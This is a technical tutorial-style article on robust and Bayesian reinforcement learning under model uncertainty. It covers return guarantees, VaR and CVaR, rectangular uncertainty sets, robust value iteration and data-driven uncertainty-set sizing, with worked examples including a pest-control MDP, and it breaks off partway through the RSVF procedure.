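# Robust, distributionally robust and soft-robust reinforcement learning, and what each can promise about return

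## The task: choosing a policy for an uncertain environment and stating what it will earn

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies sequential decisions. An agent's actions change its environment and lead to rewards, and the aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects a large total reward over time. In some fields, such as medical care, agriculture and robotics, experiments are too expensive or too slow for the agent to learn by trial and error (Petrik and Russell, 2019, *Beyond Confidence Regions*). The policy must then be learned from records of earlier decisions, which is known as batch or offline reinforcement learning. When those records are limited, many different descriptions of the environment remain plausible.

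Robust methods choose the policy that does best in the worst environment from a set of plausible ones. Distributionally robust methods consider probability distributions over environments and guard against the worst distribution. Soft-robust methods optimise an average over environments, or a mix of the average and the bad tail. Whoever deploys the policy usually wants a numerical guarantee as well, such as "the expected return is at least y with probability 95%". Some of these objectives provide one, but many do not, and exact definitions are needed to tell which do.

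### Markov decision processes, policies and return

The standard mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the textbook form, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a, s′) for that transition, and a probability distribution p₀ over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ.

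A policy π can use the whole history of states and actions. The simplest kind, a stationary deterministic policy, depends only on the current state and always takes the same action there. When the model is known, some policy of this kind is always optimal. Such policies are also the easiest to carry out and defend. Grand-Clément gives the example of a hospital, where it would be hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator picked the treatment.

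The return of a policy π in a model P is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

ρ(π, P) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

"Model" here means the transition probabilities, with the rewards known. The expectation ρ(π, P) averages over all the random outcomes possible within one model. The sum from a single run, called the realised return, can be well above or below it. The meaning of "return" varies between papers. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023), for instance, uses "return" for the random sum from one run and "value" for its expectation, so "uncertainty in returns" can mean quite different things in two papers.

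For example, *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) simulates a grower who decides during the season which pesticide to use, if any. The state is the pest population measured by traps, divided into 51 levels. Five actions represent increasingly potent pesticides. The reward is the profit from the crop minus the cost of the pesticide. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a profit ten steps ahead counts for about a third of the same profit today. The grower has 300 recorded transitions, all from one episode.

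There are 51 × 5 = 255 combinations of state and action, so the log holds barely more than one observation per combination on average, and a single episode probably never visits many of them. Each combination has its own unknown distribution over 51 next states, which simple counting can't estimate from so few observations. Lobo and colleagues instead fitted a model of exponential population growth, in which a few parameters govern all the transitions, so observations at one pest level carry information about the others. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, also recommend structured models because they can generalise among states even when there are far fewer observations than states.

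The fit was Bayesian. It started with a prior, a probability distribution over models that expresses what one believes before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the log gave the posterior, the distribution over models given the data. In the pest problem, 100 sampled models represented the posterior, each a complete set of transition probabilities. Computing a policy's return in each model gives a list of 100 returns. Most of what follows is about how to use such a list.

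The obvious approach is to average the transition probabilities into one nominal model and solve that. In the pest experiment, this nominal policy had the highest mean return of the three policies compared, but it also had a significant probability of losing more than $5,000.

### Chance inside a model and ignorance of the model

The grower's profit forecast is uncertain for two reasons. Pests breed erratically, so the season's profit would be uncertain even with a perfect model, and the grower does not have one. The literature calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. More flips improve the estimate of the probability of heads, but the next flip remains just as random.

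For a policy in an uncertain MDP the split can be exact. Write G for the realised return. The law of total variance, which *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) applies to this case, gives

Var(G) = Var over models of ρ(π, P) + average over models of Var(G within P).

The first term is the spread of the 100 numbers in the grower's list. It goes to zero as the posterior closes in on one model; the second term generally does not. (The closing-in requires data about the right things. A log that never contains the strongest pesticide could grow for ever without settling what the strongest pesticide does.)

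The two kinds of uncertainty also behave differently when someone uses the policy many times. Suppose a company applies one policy to a thousand separate fields that all follow the same model. Good and bad luck largely cancel, so the average profit per field is close to ρ(π, P), but an error in the model is the same in every field and does not cancel. This is a good reason to care about a bound on the return, even though the return is an expectation and any one field may earn more or less.

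Such errors are common. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, observe that a strategy's actual performance often differs significantly from what its designer expected, because the designer estimated the model from data. Choosing the policy with the highest estimated return adds a bias, since that policy's estimate tends to be too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Lobo and colleagues measured it in 2020 as "post-decision surprise", the true return of the chosen policy minus its estimated return. They tested each method on small random MDPs with 5 states and 3 actions, using 100 transitions logged under a random policy. When a method treated the observed transition frequencies as the true probabilities, the average surprise was clearly negative, meaning that its policies earned less on average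 than estimated. The estimated return of an optimised policy is therefore a poor candidate for y, and a worse one than the estimated return of a policy chosen without looking at the data.

### What a return guarantee asserts

A return guarantee is a number y with a stated probability, at least 1 − δ, that the return in the true model P* is no lower than y:

Pr[ ρ(π, P*) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Petrik and Russell call such a y a safe return estimate. Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, and 1 − δ is the confidence. According to Behzadian and colleagues, δ = 0 gives the worst case, δ = 0.5 gives the median, and a small positive value such as 0.05 is common in practice. A low y can also be useful, because it can persuade the owner of the problem to gather more data, keep the existing policy or try another method before anything goes wrong in deployment. Whether a policy's value in the worst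 model of a set is a safe return estimate depends on how likely the set is to contain the true model.

The probability in the formula has two standard readings, which differ in what is random. In the frequentist reading, the true model is fixed and the data are random. If we collected the 300 transitions from the same farm many times, and computed a new policy and a new y each time, y could exceed the policy's true return in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions, whatever the true model is. In the Bayesian reading, the data are fixed at the log we actually have, and the model is random and follows the posterior distribution. The policy's return must then be at least y with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

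Most people who ask for a guarantee have the Bayesian statement in mind, because it concerns this dataset and this policy. It requires a prior, and if the prior is badly chosen, such claims may turn out true far more or less often than the stated 95%. The frequentist statement needs no prior, but it guarantees how often the procedure succeeds over many hypothetical logs and assigns no probability to the farm at hand. One can test a Bayesian bound by the frequentist standard, as Petrik and Russell did in simulation. They generated 200 datasets from a known true model and counted how often each method's bound exceeded the true return. Solving the mean model gave the estimates closest to the true optimum but no meaningful protection.

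The two readings also differ over whether a bound has to cover one policy or every policy. Under the frequentist reading, the data are random, so the policy chosen from them is random too. If twenty candidate policies each have a bound that fails on 5% of datasets, and the failures are independent, at least one bound fails on 64% of datasets. Choosing the policy with the highest bound tends to select one whose bound has failed. The usual remedy is a bound that holds for all policies simultaneously, which Petrik and Russell prove for one standard construction, but this makes y smaller. Under the Bayesian reading, the data are fixed, so the policy computed from them is fixed too, and the bound only has to hold for that policy. Petrik and Russell therefore argue that Bayesian methods that protect every policy at once are needlessly cautious, which means that much of the pessimism in robust reinforcement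 learning comes from guarantees for policies that nobody will deploy.

A return guarantee applies to the expected return, not to the realised return of a single run. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs, survives each step with a known probability of 0.9, and earns nothing after it breaks. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. Because the model is known, we can guarantee this figure with certainty, but one machine in ten breaks after the first step and earns only 1. Someone who has a single machine, or a single patient, may need a bound on the realised return, which a large literature on risk-averse reinforcement learning pursues. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, exclude these methods from their comparisons because they optimise a completely different objective, even when they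 use the same risk measures.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that connect the log to the deployment. Petrik and Russell's only assumption about the data is that each recorded next state came from the true transition probabilities for the recorded state and action, whichever policy produced the log. This fails if the grower sprayed more heavily on seeing signs of an outbreak that were never recorded, because the log would then make strong pesticides look worse than they are. The guarantee also presumes that next year's pests follow the same model as last year's, that the starting conditions are similar, and that the rewards are known. Finally, it matters whether one unknown model holds throughout the run (static uncertainty) or a new one may apply at every step (dynamic uncertainty).

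A Bayesian guarantee also requires the family of models behind the posterior to be close to the truth. The pest experiment departs from this a little, perhaps on purpose. The simulated pests followed logistic growth, where the population levels off near a ceiling, while the fitted model was exponential. The true model therefore may not belong to the family the posterior describes, and a statement about 95% of that family applies to the farm only as far as the two kinds of growth agree.

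### Quantiles, value at risk and conditional value at risk

Under the Bayesian reading, the largest y that one can guarantee for a given policy is a quantile of its returns across models, a number that separates a stated fraction of the worst outcomes from the rest. Finance has a name for it, value at risk or VaR. For a random quantity X, Lobo and colleagues (in the 2024 paper) define it as

VaR_δ[X] = sup{ t : Pr[X ≥ t] ≥ 1 − δ },

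the largest number that X reaches with probability at least 1 − δ. Put X = ρ(π, P), with P drawn from the posterior, and this is the best Bayesian return guarantee for π at confidence 1 − δ. Maximising it over policies is the percentile criterion.

VaR depends only on where the cut-off falls. If the returns in the worst 5% of models dropped from slightly bad to ruinous, VaR at δ = 0.05 would not move. Conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average return over the worst δ fraction of models, so it registers the drop. The 2020 paper by Lobo and colleagues uses a formula that, with δ as the tail fraction, reads

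CVaR_δ[X] = max over b of ( b − E[max(b − X, 0)] / δ ).

For each threshold b, the formula subtracts from b the average shortfall below b, multiplied by 1/δ. The maximum occurs at b = VaR_δ[X], where the expression equals the tail average.

For the grower's 100 equally weighted models and δ = 0.05, VaR is the sixth-lowest return, because the policy earns at least that much in 95 of the models. CVaR is the mean of the five lowest returns. CVaR never exceeds VaR, so it is also a valid return guarantee at the same confidence, though the y it guarantees is usually smaller than the data would support.

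In the 2020 paper, α is the confidence, so α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of models. In the 2024 paper, α is the tail fraction, so the same choice is written α = 0.05. The 2020 definition of VaR would also pick the fifth-lowest return in the list above instead of the sixth, which hardly matters with a hundred samples but can matter with two possible models.

### Two policies and one unknown probability

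An example with only two possible models is small enough to work out by hand, and it already separates the objectives. The discount factor is 0.9. Policy A earns 1 per step for as long as it stays in a certain state. At each step it stays with an unknown probability p; once it leaves, it earns nothing more. It is still there after t steps with probability pᵗ, so its return is

1 + 0.9p + (0.9p)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9p).

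Policy A returns 10 if p = 1 and 1 if p = 0, like a cheap treatment that either keeps the pest down for good or stops working after one application. Policy B returns 4 whatever p is. We know that p is either 0 or 1, but the log contains no trial of policy A, and one trial would reveal which. The two values are equally likely in the "even" case, while p = 0 has probability 0.04 in the "rare" case.

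| | p = 1 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of policy A | 10 | 1 |
| Return of policy B | 4 | 4 |
| Probability in the even case | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability in the rare case | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Both models are deterministic, so given p, every run of A earns the same amount, and the return equals the realised return. The only uncertainty is about which model is correct.

With δ = 0.05, the worst 5% of models in the even case all have p = 0, so policy A's VaR and CVaR are both 1. In the rare case, with the same δ, policy A returns 10 with probability 0.96, which is more than 0.95, so its VaR is 10. The worst 5% consists of the whole 4% with p = 0 plus one percentage point with p = 1, so its CVaR is only (0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 10)/0.05 = 2.8. Policy B scores 4 on both measures. The choice of VaR definition matters in the even case at δ = 0.5, where policy A's VaR is 10 under the 2024 definition and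 1 under the 2020 definition.

The "10 with 95% confidence" for policy A in the rare case is a correct Bayesian guarantee, but it depends entirely on the prior because the log contains no data about p. A frequentist bound must hold for every p, including p = 0, so without observations of A it can be no higher than 1. For policy B, both approaches can guarantee 4. Given the same log, an adviser who trusts the prior can therefore recommend A and promise 10, while one who accepts only frequentist guarantees would recommend B and promise 4.

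## Optimising against the worst model: how robust Markov decision processes are solved

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set 𝒫, a set of models that we treat as possible. The aim is to find the policy whose worst return over the set is highest:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P) ].

The inner minimum is the robust value of π. In the example with policies A and B, suppose p can take any value from 0 to 1. Policy A's return, 1/(1 − 0.9p), is lowest at p = 0, so its robust value is 1. Policy B's robust value is 4, so a robust method chooses B in both the even case and the rare case, regardless of how likely p = 0 is. This can greatly lower the mean return. In the rare case, choosing A would give a mean return of 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 1 = 9.64.

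Only the lower end of the interval affects the robust value of A. If we could rule out every p below some p_min, that value would be 1/(1 − 0.9 p_min), which exceeds 4 when p_min is above 5/6.

We can find the worst case by inspection when there are two policies and one unknown number. The pest problem has 5⁵¹ stationary deterministic policies (more than 10³⁵) and 255 unknown distributions, so it needs a method that works through one state at a time. Grand-Clément traces such methods to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed the modern form in 2005, with algorithms for several kinds of uncertainty set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended this work to a wider class of sets in 2013.

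### Rectangular uncertainty sets

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the robust value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. In one proof, a traveller moves among towns joined by one-way roads, earning 1 on each visit to the home town and nothing elsewhere. An adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1, as they do on the roads out. The traveller earns least if the adversary can find a route that visits every town exactly once before returning home. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The traveller makes no decisions, so the difficulty comes entirely from the condition that links the probabilities of different towns.

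Rectangular sets have no such ties between states. There are two kinds:

- A set is rectangular by state and action (sa-rectangular) if each pair (s, a) has its own set 𝒫ₛₐ of distributions over next states, and 𝒫 contains every model that takes one distribution from each.
- A set is rectangular by state (s-rectangular) if each state s has its own set 𝒫ₛ, whose members specify one distribution for every action in s, and 𝒫 contains every model that takes one member from each. The actions within a state may depend on one another, but different states may not.

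A practical test for rectangularity is to look for an unknown parameter that appears in more than one place. In the example with policies A and B, p affects only one state and action, so any set of values for p gives a set of models that is rectangular in both senses. The fitted pest model fails the test because a few growth parameters determine the transitions from every pest level. To use the methods below, the grower would have to enlarge the set until it was rectangular, and the larger set would include models that no single growth rate could produce.

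Grand-Clément proves that state-by-state calculation gives the right answer for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the convex hull of the set of models (its members and all their weighted averages) is s-rectangular.

### The robust Bellman equation

Let v(s) be the highest worst-case return that a policy can secure from state s. In an ordinary MDP, where the model is known, v satisfies the Bellman equation

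v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ], summing over next states s′.

The best action maximises the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

Now let the set be sa-rectangular. The adversary's choice for one pair (s, a) leaves its options for all other pairs open. It can therefore pick the distribution for the first step separately from everything that follows. If the process later returns to s, the adversary faces the same problem as before, so the same distribution is again the worst. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

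v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

One enormous minimisation over complete models has become a separate small one for each state and action.

The equation has exactly one solution. Let Tv be its right-hand side, and suppose two guesses, v and w, differ by at most d in any state. For a given action and distribution p, switching from v to w changes the sum by at most γd, because the probabilities add up to 1. If every number in a collection changes by at most γd, so do its minimum and maximum, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γd. Since γ is below 1, T is a contraction, which means that it shrinks all distances by a fixed factor. Applying it repeatedly therefore leads from any starting guess to the same fixed point, where v = Tv.

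This argument does not use rectangularity, so the iteration also converges when the set is not rectangular, but to the solution for a larger, rectangular set. The result is still a lower bound on the return the best policy can guarantee, though it may be far too low.

### The worst distribution in an L1 ball

𝒫ₛₐ is often an L1 ball around the nominal distribution p̄, as it is in Petrik and Russell. The ball contains every distribution p for which the absolute differences |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| add up to at most a radius ψ. Moving probability m from one next state to another changes two entries by m each, which uses 2m of the radius, so the adversary can move a total probability of at most ψ/2.

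Let u(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) be the value of landing in s′. The adversary wants the average of u to be as low as possible, and a short procedure finds the minimum:

1. Sort the next states by u.
2. Add ψ/2 to the probability of the worst one, or as much as brings it to 1 if that is less.
3. Remove the same amount from the best one. If its probability runs out, continue with the second best, and so on.

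Each unit of probability moved lowers the average by the difference in u between its old and new places, so moves from the best to the worst do the most damage. Here is an example with three next states:

| | Good | Middling | Bad | Average of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value u | 10 | 6 | 1 | |
| Nominal probabilities | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Worst case, ψ = 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Worst case, ψ = 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
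| Worst case, ψ = 1.6 or more | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

With ψ = 0.8, the adversary can move 0.4 of probability. It takes all 0.3 from the good state and 0.1 from the middling one.

If the reward depends only on the state and action, sorting by u is the same as sorting by v, so one sort works for every state and action. A drawback of the L1 ball is that it allows probability to move to next states whose nominal probability is zero. In the pest problem, the adversary could send an almost clean field straight to the heaviest infestation with probability ψ/2, unless the grower excludes such jumps from the set. The value of ψ has to come from the data.

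### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration applies T until the values settle:

1. Start with v(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For each state and action, solve the inner minimisation with the current v.
3. Set the new v(s) to the highest of these minima over the actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ), where ε is the error we are willing to accept. Each v(s) is then within ε of the solution.
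5. In each state, choose the action with the highest minimum.

Grand-Clément bounds both the number of rounds and the error. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and a first round that changes no value by more than 1, 70 rounds are enough to produce a policy whose robust value is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) = 0.18 of the best possible. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so problems that give more weight to distant rewards need more rounds.

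The machine from the earlier example earns 1 per step and survives each step with probability 0.9, but now 0.9 is only an estimate, with an L1 ball of radius 0.2 around it. The owner may also sell a working machine at any time for 4, which ends the process. Ordinary value iteration uses the nominal model. In the first round, the value of a working machine rises from 0 to 4, because selling earns more than running it for one step. In the second, it rises to 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 4.24. It keeps rising towards 5.26, so the owner should keep the machine. In robust value iteration, the adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from survival to breakdown. The value is again 4 after the first round, but running the machine now gives only 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 4 = 3.88, so the value stays at 4 and the owner should sell.

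Without the option to sell, the robust value would be 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57. An error of 0.1 in the survival probability removes about a third of the return because the error compounds at each step.

Stopping early is safe if the rewards are never negative and v starts at zero. The values then never fall from one round to the next, and the policy from step 5 after any round has a robust value at least as high as the current v. If the set contains the true model, the owner can therefore use the current value as y without waiting for convergence.

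### A game against nature

The max-min problem is a zero-sum game in which the decision maker picks a policy and an opponent, traditionally called nature, picks the model that minimises that policy's return. Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and Satia and Lave noted their resemblance to robust MDPs in the first paper on robust MDPs.

The two kinds of rectangular set correspond to different rules about what nature sees. With an sa-rectangular set, nature sees the decision maker's action before choosing the distribution of the next state. Randomising cannot help, because nature sees the result of the draw, so some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal. This is an advantage for a hospital that would rather not explain randomised decisions.

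With an s-rectangular set, nature chooses distributions for all the actions in a state before it sees which one the decision maker has drawn. The players in effect move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the best policy may have to randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with γ = 0.5, the first action reaches a good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the agent stays put and tries again. An immediate success is worth 1 with the first action and 2 with the second. Always taking the same action has a robust value of 0, because nature can choose p so that the action never succeeds. Taking the first action with probability √3 − 1 (about 0.73) secures a return of about 0.85 whatever p is.

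Randomising helps the agent only because the same p applies to both actions. If the set were sa-rectangular, nature could block both actions at once, and every policy would have a robust value of 0.

For s-rectangular sets that are closed and convex (containing all weighted averages of their members), and for closed sa-rectangular sets even without convexity, it does not matter whether the policy or the model is chosen first. There is a worst model P° such that the best robust policy is also optimal in the ordinary MDP with model P°. An expert can then judge whether the environment could really behave like P°. However, if the best robust policy randomises, solving the ordinary MDP for P° may give a policy that is not robust. In the example, P° has p of about 0.73, where both actions have a return of 0.85. An ordinary solver could choose either action, and each has a robust value of 0.

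Convexity matters because it stops the agent from learning which model it faces. Suppose an s-rectangular set contains only two models, one in which the first action always leads to a reward and one in which the second does. A policy that tries one action at random and then sticks with whatever works earns much more than any stationary policy. In Grand-Clément's version, where rewards come at every second step and γ = 0.9, the learning policy earns about 4.3 and the best stationary policy about 2.4. Once the set also contains all mixtures of the two models, nature can choose the even mixture, in which trying an action once gives the agent no useful information.

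When the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, nature can't lower a stationary policy's expected return more by changing the model at every step than by keeping the worst model fixed. The robust value is therefore also a lower bound on expected return in an environment that drifts, as long as the model stays within the set.

### What the calculation costs

For an ordinary MDP with S states and A actions, one round of value iteration takes a number of operations proportional to AS². For sa-rectangular L1 balls and rewards that depend only on the state and action, the robust version needs one extra sort per round, and each inner minimisation then takes at most about S steps, so the total number of operations is of the same order.

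Sets that are rectangular only by state are harder, because nature's choices for the different actions constrain one another. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, consider sets in which the total deviation from the nominal distributions, summed over the actions in a state, is at most κ. Their method picks a trial value β for the state and computes, for each action, the smallest deviation that brings the average of u down to β. If these deviations sum to no more than κ, nature can hold every action at or below β, so no policy, even a randomised one, can guarantee more than β. Otherwise the state is worth more than β. Each test halves the range in which the value can lie.

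With a weighted L1 distance as the measure of deviation, a round takes time on the order of AS² log S, a factor of S less than the previous best method. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are, the time is AS² log A, and with a weighted L2 (Euclidean) distance it rises to AS³. These figures omit a further logarithmic factor for the accuracy required. General-purpose solvers need about A³S³ in practice. For a problem the size of the pest model, with 51 states and 5 actions, AS² is about 13,000 and A³S³ is about 16.6 million. These are growth rates, not running times, but Ho and colleagues also found in experiments that their algorithms were several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver.

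Faster methods can produce more cautious policies. Ho and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Derman and colleagues that takes almost the same time as solving an ordinary MDP. It is fast because it allows the worst-case model to have "probabilities" that are negative or don't add up to 1, so the policy guards against models that cannot exist.

### A bound that holds if the set contains the true model

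Suppose that robust value iteration returns a policy π with robust value y. If the true model P* belongs to 𝒫, then the return of π in P* cannot be lower than the minimum over 𝒫, which is y. It follows that

Pr[ ρ(π, P*) ≥ y ] ≥ Pr[ P* is in 𝒫 ].

The right-hand side is the fraction of datasets whose set contains the true model P* under the frequentist reading, and the posterior probability that the set contains P* under the Bayesian one. Whenever the set contains P*, the bound holds for every policy at once, so choosing the best policy does not weaken it.

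The bound can also hold when the true model lies outside the set. Petrik and Russell show that it holds if, in every state and for the action π takes there, the worst average of the next states' robust values over 𝒫ₛₐ is no higher than their average under the true probabilities. In the three-state example with ψ = 0.4, suppose the true probabilities are 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Their L1 distance from the nominal ones is 1, so they lie far outside the ball, but the true average of u is 6.4, which is above the worst-case average of 4.4.

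The max-min calculation does not measure the probability that the uncertainty set contains the true model. Suppose the set for policies A and B contains only p = 1. A robust method then chooses A and reports a robust value of 10 in both the even case and the rare case. In the rare case, the set has posterior probability 0.96, so 10 is a return guarantee at 95% confidence, but in the even case the probability that A earns 10 is only one half.

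## Setting the size of the uncertainty set from data

A robust value is a valid bound on return whenever the uncertainty set contains the true model. The usual way to get a guarantee is therefore to fix δ and use the logged data to build a set that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) describes the 2013 work by Wiesemann and colleagues as constructing such a set from the observed history of states and actions. Many distributionally robust methods also let the user pick the size by hand, but then there is no stated probability that the bound is valid.

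A larger uncertainty set is more likely to contain the true model, but its worst case is also worse, so the user wants the smallest set that still gives the guarantee they need. Most of the difficulty is in finding that size.

### Dividing δ among states and actions

An sa-rectangular set made of L1 balls contains the true model only if every one of its SA balls contains its true distribution.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if each ball fails to contain its true distribution with probability at most δ/(SA), the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. In the pest problem, with 255 pairs of state and action and δ = 0.05, this requires each ball to contain its true distribution with probability at least about 0.9998.

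The union bound holds however the misses are related, but how loose it is depends on their correlation. If the 255 misses were independent, the chance of at least one would be 0.0488, so the bound of 0.05 would be almost exact. But the pest model has only a few growth parameters, and an error in one affects many balls at once. In the extreme case where all the balls miss together or none do, each could be allowed to miss with probability 0.05 instead of 0.0002, so all of them could be much smaller.

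### The Hoeffding radius

The first construction needs no prior. Let n be the number of recorded transitions from a state and action, and let p̄ be the observed frequencies of the next states. Petrik and Russell derive the radius of an L1 ball around p̄ as follows:

1. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of next states.
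2. For one fixed group, p̄ gives the fraction of the n observations that landed in it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded observations can stray from its expectation. Here it implies that the fraction exceeds the true probability by ψ/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nψ²/2).
3. There are 2^S groups of next states, so by the union bound the L1 distance reaches ψ with probability at most 2^S · exp(−nψ²/2).
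4. Setting this equal to δ/(SA) and solving for ψ gives the radius:

ψ = √( (2/n) · log(SA · 2^S / δ) ), with the natural logarithm.

In the pest problem, the logarithm is 43.9, of which the groups of next states contribute 35.4 and the 255 pairs only 5.5. No two distributions are more than 2 apart in L1 distance, so a radius of 2 or more rules out nothing. The grower would need 22 observations of a pair to get the radius below 2. A radius of 0.2, which still lets the adversary move a tenth of the probability, takes about 2,200 observations per pair, or 560,000 in all, while the logged data contain 300.

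Some problems allow a smaller radius because we know the order of the states' values in advance. For example, an inventory manager is never worse off with more stock, and a patient's prospects do not improve as the disease gets worse. The adversary then moves probability down this order, so only groups of the form "this state and everything better" matter. There are about S of these, and Petrik and Russell show that S can replace 2^S in the formula. If the grower's value always falls as pests increase, a radius of 0.2 takes about 620 observations per pair. The algorithm must also keep the values it computes in this order.

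### The credible-region radius

The Bayesian construction uses the posterior. A credible region is a set to which the posterior gives a stated probability, here 1 − δ/(SA) for each pair. No formula gives its radius, but Petrik and Russell compute it by sampling:

1. Draw many distributions for the state and action from the posterior.
2. Average them to get the centre p̄.
3. Compute each sample's L1 distance from p̄ and sort the distances.
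4. Take as the radius the distance that all but a fraction δ/(SA) of the samples stay within.

The advantage of the posterior is that it can include knowledge missing from the counts for a single state-action pair. If an action never appears in the log, the Hoeffding formula has n = 0, so the ball must include every distribution, but a structured model such as the grower's can still narrow the range.

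The method needs enough samples that some fall far into the tail. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 per state-action pair in their experiments, and they assume in the theory that sampling error is negligible. In the pest problem, δ/(SA) is about 1 in 5,100, so 1,000 samples would usually include none from the relevant part of the tail.

### Ten observations of three next states

Petrik and Russell illustrate the sets with an MDP that has three states and one action. The log contains ten transitions from the first state: 3 to state one, 2 to state two and 5 to state three. These frequencies exactly match the true probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Let δ = 0.1, and suppose the next states have values 0, 0 and 1. The true average next-state value is then the probability of reaching state three, which is 0.5. We can compare the methods by how much of this value each can guarantee.

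With SA = 3 and 2^S = 8, the Hoeffding radius is √(0.2 × log 240), or about 1.05. The adversary can move half that much probability, 0.52, which is more than the 0.5 available in state three, so the worst case is 0. We already had this lower bound before seeing any data, because no value is below 0.

For the Bayesian sets, the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for unknown probabilities, with parameters (1, 1, 1), which makes all distributions over the three states equally likely. Adding the counts gives a Dirichlet posterior with parameters (4, 3, 6) and mean (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). The credible region around this mean has a radius of about 0.62. The adversary can move 0.31 of the probability out of state three, which leaves 0.15 there.

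If we only care about these next-state values, we can compute the bound directly from the posterior, without using the ball. The probability of reaching state three is at least 0.22 with posterior probability 1 − 0.1/3, so 0.22 is the best bound at the same confidence.

| Method | L1 radius | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1.05 | 0 |
| Hoeffding, order of values known | 0.95 | 0.03 |
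| Credible region | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Posterior quantile for values (0, 0, 1) | none | 0.22 |
| True average | | 0.5 |

The posterior probability that the true average is below 0.15 is only about 0.5%, so the credible region uses less than a sixth of the 3.3% failure budget for this pair. Splitting δ three ways also lowers the quantile. If this were the only uncertain pair, it would get the full 10%, and the quantile would be 0.29.

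### What a confidence region protects that nobody needs

The gap between 0.15 and 0.22 arises because requiring the ball to contain the true distribution is stronger than a guarantee for one policy requires. If the ball contains the true distribution with probability 1 − δ, then with probability 1 − δ the worst average over the ball is no higher than the true average for every list of next-state values at once. A guarantee for one policy only requires the inequality to hold with probability 1 − δ for the list of values that the robust calculation ends up with.

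Which models give a low expected value depends on the list of values. For (0, 0, 1), they are the models where state three is unlikely, and for (2, 1, 0), they are the ones where it is very likely. A confidence region has to account for both kinds within a total error probability of δ, while a bound for one list can use all of δ on the models that give that list a low expected value.

Protecting every list of values also protects every policy, since each policy's values are one such list. Only the frequentist reading requires this. Under that reading, the robust values and p̄ come from the same random observations, so an unlucky log can distort both.

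Petrik and Russell note that a suitable choice of prior can make the reduction in the size of the uncertainty set as large or as small as one likes, and they leave a general analysis open.

### RSVF: protecting only the values that matter

The smallest set depends on the robust values, which we can't compute without the set. Russel and Petrik proposed a way around this circularity in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) and developed it in their 2019 paper. They call the method RSVF, for "robustification with sensible value functions". A value function lists a value for each state.

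We usually can't avoid the circle by treating all value functions separately. Suppose that for each one we keep the distributions under which its average is at least its posterior quantile, then take the distributions kept for every value function. The constraints from other value functions can remove the distributions that bring the worst case for ours down to its quantile. The worst case over the remaining distributions can then be higher than the quantile, which would make the bound too high.

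RSVF starts from a guess and adds value functions as it finds that it needs them:

1. Choose an initial value function, such as the optimal one for the nominal model, and start a list with it.
2. For each state and action and each value function v on the list, compute from posterior samples the largest number g that the true average of v reaches with probability at least 1 − δ/(SA).
3. For each state and action, find the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every v on the list, at least one distribution whose average of v is no higher than g. This is a linear program, and the centre of the ball is free to move.
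4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a policy and its robust value function v̂.
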